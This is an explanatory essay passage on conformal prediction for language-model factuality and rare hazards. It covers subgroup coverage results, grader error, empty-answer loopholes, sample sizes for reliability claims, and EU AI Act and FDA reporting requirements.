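In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured coverage on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people. They grouped the people by how many views their Wikipedia pages received in one month. The least-viewed group, with fewer than 100 views, made up 1.5% of the data. With a single threshold for all groups, coverage was substantially lower for less-viewed people, who probably appeared less often in the model's training data.

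Their remedy lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt. It uses the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues developed for overlapping groups, which includes the new example in the fit. Coverage was then accurate at every level of popularity. The filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Each calibration set held 5,890 biographies, so only about 88 came from the rarest group.

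This experiment defined coverage more loosely, counting an answer as a success if it had at most three false claims, so a covered biography of an obscure person may still contain three. A guarantee of zero errors would have left little text, because the confidence measures separated true claims from false ones poorly.

### Medical questions

In a second experiment, on several thousand medical questions, Cherian and colleagues required zero false claims. With a 90% target, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. They then trained a weighted combination of four confidence measures to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the average to 39%.

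Another approach fixes the amount of text to keep and lets the guarantee vary. It uses a separate part of the data to predict, for each prompt, the guarantee level at which the filter would keep at least 70% of the claims. The filter then runs at that level and reports it to the user. For a question about the shingles vaccine, filtering with a 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer, while filtering with a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the dataset, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85%.

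These levels have their own subgroup guarantee. If the user lists groups of prompts and bands of levels, the average reported level in each combination equals the actual rate of answers without false claims. For example, among answers in one group with levels between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim.

This is more informative than a fixed guarantee that removes almost all of the answer, but it can allow many errors in important answers. The 63% level permits a false claim in 37% of such answers. The researchers suggest that the same method could set a stricter level for high-stakes prompts, but in this experiment they used it to relax the level. They grouped questions by dataset, so the results do not show how coverage varies with how harmful a wrong answer would be.

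### Many overlapping groups

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, calibrated for 77 overlapping groups at once. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people, whose names came from the short answers or Wikipedia articles accompanying a collection of Google queries. The groups combined attributes such as sex, nationality, whether the person played professional sport, and the number of facts about them in Wikidata, a public database.

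Ordinary methods reached the target on average, but their average error across the groups was as high as 10 points in some settings. The table shows one comparison at a 90% target. Both versions use quantile regression on the claims' confidences, and the second also includes group membership. Each figure is a distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points:

| Groups | Llama 2, without → with group membership | Mistral, without → with group membership |
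|---|---|---|
| People with few Wikidata facts | 5.6 → 1.7 | 6.6 → 1.2 |
| Average of the five groups that improved most | 5.8 → 1.9 | 7.3 → 1.7 |
| Average of the five groups that worsened most | 1.8 → 2.7 | 2.0 → 3.0 |

The second and third rows overstate typical changes, because the researchers chose those groups by how much they changed. The first row is more informative, since having few Wikidata facts is a reasonable sign that a topic is rare. Errors of 1 or 2 points may be noise, because a group with 150 test biographies would miss the target by about 2 points on average even if its true coverage were exactly 90%. The measure also does not separate undercoverage from overcoverage.

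The claims' confidences were less accurate for some groups than for others, which helps explain the problem. After a standard correction fitted to all the data, Llama 2's confidences differed from the actual rate of true claims by about 1.5 points overall, but by about 24 points in the worst group, which was people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata facts. When the same confidence corresponds to different rates of true claims in different groups, no single threshold can work equally well for all of them.

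Adding group membership barely changed the number of claims the filters kept per biography. However, the improvement was shown only in experiments. The regression leaves out the new example, and earlier tests showed that this can lower coverage when there are many groups. Liu and Wu's other method repeatedly corrects the worst group's threshold. They found the stopping rule behind its theoretical guarantee too cautious, so they replaced it.

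### Hard prompts and sampled sets

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, applied prompt-dependent thresholds to sampled sets. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control, estimates a prompt's difficulty from the samples, for example by their average verifier score. It allows higher scores for harder prompts, again using quantile regression with the new example included.

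On simulated data with a 90% target, a single threshold gave 90% coverage on average but only 57% in the worst of ten difficulty groups. The new method raised the lowest coverage in any group to 89% and reduced the average set size from 16.7 answers to 15.5.

Results with Llama 3 8B were less clear. GSM8K contains school maths problems, which the researchers divided into five equal groups by difficulty. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, with roughly the hardest 7.5% in one group and the rest in another. Each cell gives average coverage, coverage in the lowest group and the average number of answers per set:

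| Method | GSM8K, 95% target | TriviaQA, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 95.1%; 79.9%; 4.7 | 80.0%; 65.1%; 1.4 |
| Threshold by difficulty, full set | 95.2%; 88.8%; 4.6 | 80.1%; 76.3%; 1.7 |
| Threshold by difficulty, shortened set | 94.8%; 88.5%; 2.4 | 76.2%; 65.4%; 1.2 |
| Same number of top answers for every prompt | 96.4%; 86.5%; 1.0 | 81.6%; 69.7%; 1.8 |

Compared with using a single threshold, the full set raised coverage for the lowest group by 9 points on GSM8K and 11 on TriviaQA. The shortened set keeps answers in the order they were sampled, up to the best accepted one, and discards later ones. The theorem applies only to the full set. On TriviaQA, the shortened set missed the average coverage target by 4 points and barely helped the hard group.

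On GSM8K, the simplest method, returning only the top answer, gave higher average coverage than any of the conformal sets. Its coverage for the lowest group was about 2 points behind, which is within the variation between data splits. Someone who wanted a usable answer to a maths problem would probably prefer one answer to a choice of four or five.

Ye and colleagues also offer a stricter version with a guarantee for the particular calibration set. They used this version for the full sets in the real-data table. The extra guarantee is called "conditional coverage", but it concerns coverage averaged over prompts. The guarantee for groups still averages over calibration sets.

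### Groups of prompts have no natural borders

"Prompts about rare topics" has no agreed definition, whereas a hospital can look up a scanner's make. The studies used page views, database entries, source datasets and verifier scores as substitutes. A question about the dose of a medicine during pregnancy could belong to a group for medicines, one for pregnancy or one for numerical answers, and each group might need a different threshold.

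On TriviaQA with a 70% target, coverage of the hard group was 49% with a single threshold for all prompts. It rose to 69% when the threshold rule divided prompts into hard and easy the same way as the test, but only to 53% and 57% with two other measures of difficulty. A developer who calibrates by one definition of "hard" therefore gets much lower coverage for prompts that are hard in another sense.

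The available descriptions also don't cover some prompts. For example, a person without a Wikipedia page has no page views, yet a model is especially likely to invent facts about such a person. Future users may also ask about different topics, which again raises the problem of shifts within a group.

### The grader can be wrong

The guarantee concerns claims that the grader would accept, whether or not they are true. Mohri and Hashimoto state that it holds for any grader, including an automated fact checker. They labelled their own data because they found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Labelling by hand was feasible for 150 prompts but not for thousands, so the later studies of long answers used language models as graders. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether reference answers, many of them written by other language models,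 supported its claims.

Let e be the share of accepted answers that contain a false claim the grader missed. True coverage can then fall to (1−α)(1−e), but no lower. With a 90% target and e = 5%, this lower bound is 85.5%. If the grader is less reliable on rare topics and e is 20% there, the lower bound for those topics is 72%, even though the nominal coverage from group-wise calibration is 90%. A test that uses the same grader cannot detect this gap between nominal and true coverage.

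An expert could check a random sample of accepted answers from the rare group. If 59 independent answers contain no missed errors, their rate e among the group's accepted answers is below 5% with 95% confidence.

Graders can also reject true claims, which makes the filter delete too much. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, it will reject at least one claim in about a third of error-free answers that contain 20 claims. For biographies, the grader typically checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Articles about obscure people are often short, so they may not support every true claim. Some of the extra deletion on rare topics may therefore be due to short articles as well as invented facts.

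### An empty answer counts as covered

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so a method that deletes claims can reach any coverage target by returning empty answers. An empty answer corresponds to a prediction set that contains every possible answer. If a group has too few calibration prompts to set its own finite threshold, the method deletes every claim in that group's answers, and the group's measured coverage is 100%.

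Even when a group has enough data, 90% coverage can hide a high error rate among the answers that users actually see. All the misses occur in answers that still contain text, so the error rate among those answers is the group's miscoverage divided by the share that are not empty:

| Share of answers emptied | Share of remaining answers with a false claim, at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
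| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% |

Answers about rare topics are the most at risk of being emptied, because prompt-dependent thresholds delete more claims there to reach the target. In the original experiment, however, most GPT-4 biographies lost about half of their claims at an 80% target and remained informative. That result is an average over 50 people, and a newer or older model's output would lose a different amount of text.

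Sampled sets avoid this problem because an empty set counts as a miss. On TriviaQA with a 70% target, the full sets from Ye and colleagues held 0.99 answers on average, so some were empty and lowered the measured coverage.

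## What should a reliability claim about rare, safety-relevant inputs state?

A developer who claims that a system is reliable on rare hazards should report its coverage among hazards, the number of hazards used to calculate that figure, and how often the system raises an alarm on ordinary inputs. Average coverage is no substitute because, if hazards make up 0.1% of inputs, a system with 99% average coverage can miss every one of them.

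### One hazard in a thousand images

Suppose 0.1% of the images from the railway-crossing camera show a hazard, and the developer wants 99% coverage of those images. An ordinary 99% guarantee allows the prediction sets to miss 1% of all images, which is ten times as many as show a hazard. The sets could omit "hazard" for every hazard image and still meet the guarantee by covering 99.1% of clear images.

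The developer could guarantee coverage of hazards by setting a stricter average target, because a class with frequency π has miscoverage of at most α/π. For 99% coverage of hazards, α must be 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, so the average target is 99.999% and a finite threshold needs at least 99,999 calibration images. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single labelling mistake can determine it. If annotators mislabel one image in 10,000, the set contains about ten mistakes. A clear image mislabelled "hazard" gets a very high score, and a threshold that high puts both labels in almost every prediction set.

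Setting a separate threshold for the hazard class requires only 99 hazard images. A random sample of 99,000 images contains that many on average, and a sample of 116,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least that many. This is about as many images as the strict average guarantee requires, but the threshold for clear images can stay low. An expert can also recheck the roughly 100 hazard labels by hand.

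| Approach | Labelled data needed | Coverage of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% average | 99 images of any kind | Possibly zero |
| 99.999% average | 99,999 images of any kind | At least 99%, averaged over calibration sets |
| Separate hazard threshold | 99 hazards, or about 99,000 random images | At least 99%, averaged over calibration sets |
| Separate hazard threshold at the highest score | 299 hazards, or about 299,000 random images | At least 99% for the installed threshold, with 95% confidence |

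Collecting hazards directly takes much less work than searching for them in random images, but the collected hazards must resemble those the camera will record in use. Suppose the developer stages hazards in daylight, and the resulting threshold covers 99% of daytime hazards but only 60% of those at night. If 30% of real hazards occur at night, overall coverage of hazards is about 87%.

Using the model to find hazards is riskier still. Suppose annotators look only at images to which the model assigns a hazard probability of at least 5%. Every hazard they find then has a score of 0.95 or lower, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.95. The system will miss every hazard with a probability below 5%, and a test set collected the same way will contain none of these misses.

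### Checking the threshold on new hazards

If the installed threshold missed 1% of hazards, the chance of missing none of 299 independent new hazards would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if a test of 299 hazards produces no misses, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The same claim requires 473 hazards if the threshold misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

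The developer has to choose the sample size before the test. Suppose a developer plans to test 299 hazards but, after one miss, adds 174 more to reach 473. A threshold with a 1% miss rate then has a 7.6% chance of passing, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

The 299 hazards must also be separate events. Three hundred video frames of one stalled car count as one hazard, because the model is likely to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

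A threshold that only just meets the 99% target will usually fail this test. Even a threshold with 99.5% coverage has a 22% chance of getting through 299 hazards without a miss. If the developer calibrated on 99 hazards and used the highest score as the threshold, the test has no miss exactly when the highest of the 398 calibration and test scores belongs to a calibration hazard, which has a probability of 99/398, or 25%. Using the highest score from 1,000 calibration hazards raises this probability to 77% but also produces more false alarms.

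Claims about several kinds of hazard need more data. To show 99% coverage for each of people, vehicles and fallen objects, with 95% confidence that all three claims hold, the developer needs 408 hazards of each kind without a miss.

### What to report

These calculations lead to seven items that a reader needs in order to judge the claim:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The population behind each average, including sites and dates | Hazards may be more common or harder to recognize elsewhere |
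| The groups, and when the developer fixed them | A developer who picks groups after seeing the scores can invalidate their thresholds or leave out the failures |
| Calibration and test examples in each group | Measured coverage of 99% has an exact 95% interval of 94.6% to nearly 100% with 100 cases, but 98.8% to 99.2% with 10,000 |
| The lowest group coverage, with an interval that holds for all groups at once | The lowest of many noisy figures is usually too low, and some of many separate intervals will probably be wrong |
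| Set size or abstention rate in each group | A system can reach 100% coverage by returning every answer or by referring every case to a human |
| The treatment of groups too small to calibrate | With 20 hazards and a 99% target, an infinite threshold gives 100% coverage, while the highest score gives 95.2% |
| The model version | A new model produces new scores, so the old threshold may no longer fit |

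The Alzheimer's audit by Zhong and colleagues is a useful model for most of this list. Some of their intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples clusters of related data instead of single visits. For patients with an MMSE below 24, separate bands with a 95% target had 67% coverage (interval 54% to 84%). Each interval applies to one group, so the intervals do not provide joint confidence for all the groups.

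### Rewriting a claim

A brochure for the railway camera might contain the sentence "Our system detects hazards with guaranteed 99% reliability." A reader could not tell whether the 99% refers to all images or only to those showing hazards, or whether it comes from a theorem or a test.

Suppose the developer's evidence is as follows. Before calibration, the developer named three kinds of hazard. New tests then covered 408 of 408 people, 408 of 408 vehicles and 59 of 60 fallen objects, and 5% of clear images also raised an alarm. The evidence supports a longer claim:

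> We tested version 3.1 on independent events at 40 crossings between January and June 2026. With 95% confidence for all three figures together, the system raises an alarm for at least 99% of people, 99% of vehicles and 90% of fallen objects on the track. We chose these groups before calibration and set one threshold for all hazards from 299 other events. The system also raises an alarm for 5% of clear images, or about 50 false alarms for each real hazard. We make no claim about other kinds of hazard, or about crossings and weather unlike those in the test.

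The measured coverage for fallen objects is 98.3%, but with 60 cases the lower limit is only 90%. A buyer who needs 99% can see that the developer has not shown it. The false-alarm rate may matter just as much, because staff who see 50 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the alarms.

### Common misreadings

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Jessica Hullman lists four misconceptions she noticed in papers on medical applications.

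Hullman warns against treating conformal prediction as a measure of the uncertainty of an individual case. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that credits the method with "personalized measures of uncertainty". The prediction set does depend on the patient's data, but the guaranteed rate is an average over many patients. Likewise, if a camera system's prediction set contains only "clear", a 99% guarantee does not mean that this image has less than a 1% chance of showing a hazard. A reader asked Hullman whether one could still say that a model cannot classify a particular case at the desired confidence. She accepted this wording, provided that nobody takes it to mean the true probability for that case is known.

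The score can be low even when an input barely resembles the training data. For example, if the model is 99.9% sure that a foggy image is clear, the answer "clear" has a score of 0.001. The score therefore doesn't reliably measure how strange an input is or detect a change in the data, although some papers describe it that way.

Newer methods still rely on assumptions to withstand such changes. Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which seems to her to assume the least, requires the user to choose which changes to protect against. If the user lists darkness but not fog, the guarantee does not cover a foggier winter.

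The fourth misconception is excessive scepticism. Some versions of conformal prediction guarantee coverage within each group or class, such as the one that uses the separate hazard threshold. Some critics overlook these versions and dismiss the method because its simplest version guarantees only average coverage.

Kladny and colleagues warn against relying on an average over calibration sets, and call for reporting practices that make clear to clinicians and regulators what to expect from a conformal predictor after deployment. Reporting counts for each group does this, because readers can use them to calculate how far coverage may differ from the target level.

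### When average coverage is enough

A reader who forecasts health-insurance claims replied to Hullman that coverage had been very good over long periods. The reader had expected Covid to disrupt the forecasts, but it did not. This is one user's anecdote, but the setting suits average coverage well because the reader works with large batches of predictions, where it makes sense to control the overall error rate.

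If every miss does the same amount of harm c, the expected harm per prediction is c times the average miscoverage, however the misses are spread across groups. The average guarantee therefore limits this expected harm. A 99% target needs only 99 labelled examples of any kind, and nobody has to define groups or record sensitive attributes. The guarantee also gives some protection to large groups.

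Unequal harms undermine this argument. Suppose that hazards are 0.1% of images, that missing a clear image does 1 unit of harm and missing a hazard does 1,000, and that average miscoverage is 1%. If all the misses are clear images, the expected harm per image is 0.01 units. If the system misses every hazard, hazards make up a tenth of the misses, and the expected harm is about 1.01 units, roughly 100 times as much for the same average miscoverage.

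The insurance forecaster also suggested using a fall in coverage as a warning that the data have changed. This could detect broad changes, but not changes confined to rare hazards. If coverage of hazards fell from 99% to zero, average coverage would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Even with 10,000 labelled images a month, chance alone typically moves a measured average of 99% by that much.

The same reader doubted that population coverage should matter much to an individual patient. A hospital might find nearly all cases of a disease by ordering a biopsy whenever the predicted probability reaches 1%, but a patient at 1% may reasonably decline an invasive test. Subgroup coverage does not resolve this objection, because it is still an average over the members of a group.

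### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, three of the required contents bear on rare inputs:

- the level of accuracy that users can expect, the metrics behind it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use of the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
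- "when appropriate", performance for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

The third point applies to patients over 80, but apparently not to fog or fallen trees, which are not groups of people. Those fit better under the first two points, which require the provider to disclose circumstances but do not explicitly require a separate measurement for each one. Article 13 sets no minimum coverage, sample size or confidence level. A provider could probably meet its wording with far less than the seven items above.

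According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people concerned. Testing by ethnicity or health can require sensitive personal data. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

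The Omnibus also postponed Article 13, which has not yet taken effect:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The examples in the table come from *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Paul Weiss. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The Commission may limit specific requirements where product-safety law already provides equivalent protection, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

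In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed more detailed reporting for medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is not binding. The FDA warns in it that good performance in some subgroups can mask worse performance in others when developers evaluate only the total population. It recommends that device labelling include:

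- performance in important subgroups, generally by patient characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity, by site, and by the equipment that collected the data;
- a confidence interval for every performance estimate;
- subgroup results for each operating point, where applicable, since a different alarm threshold changes both misses and false alarms;
- known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease.

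In the draft, the FDA also recommends a statistical analysis plan that specifies the subgroup analysis in advance, as Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* explains. Developers should also describe any differences between the model version they tested and the one they release, so that the FDA can check that nobody adjusted the model to suit the test data.

These recommendations match much of the list above and suit conformal methods well. For the railway camera, coverage of hazards is the same as sensitivity, one of the FDA's example metrics. But the recommendation on confidence intervals does not require intervals that hold for all groups at once. A developer could follow it by reporting separate 95% intervals for 20 subgroups, even though, on average, one of those intervals would be wrong.

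The guidance may change before it is final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027. The agency also plans to draft separate advice on generative AI.
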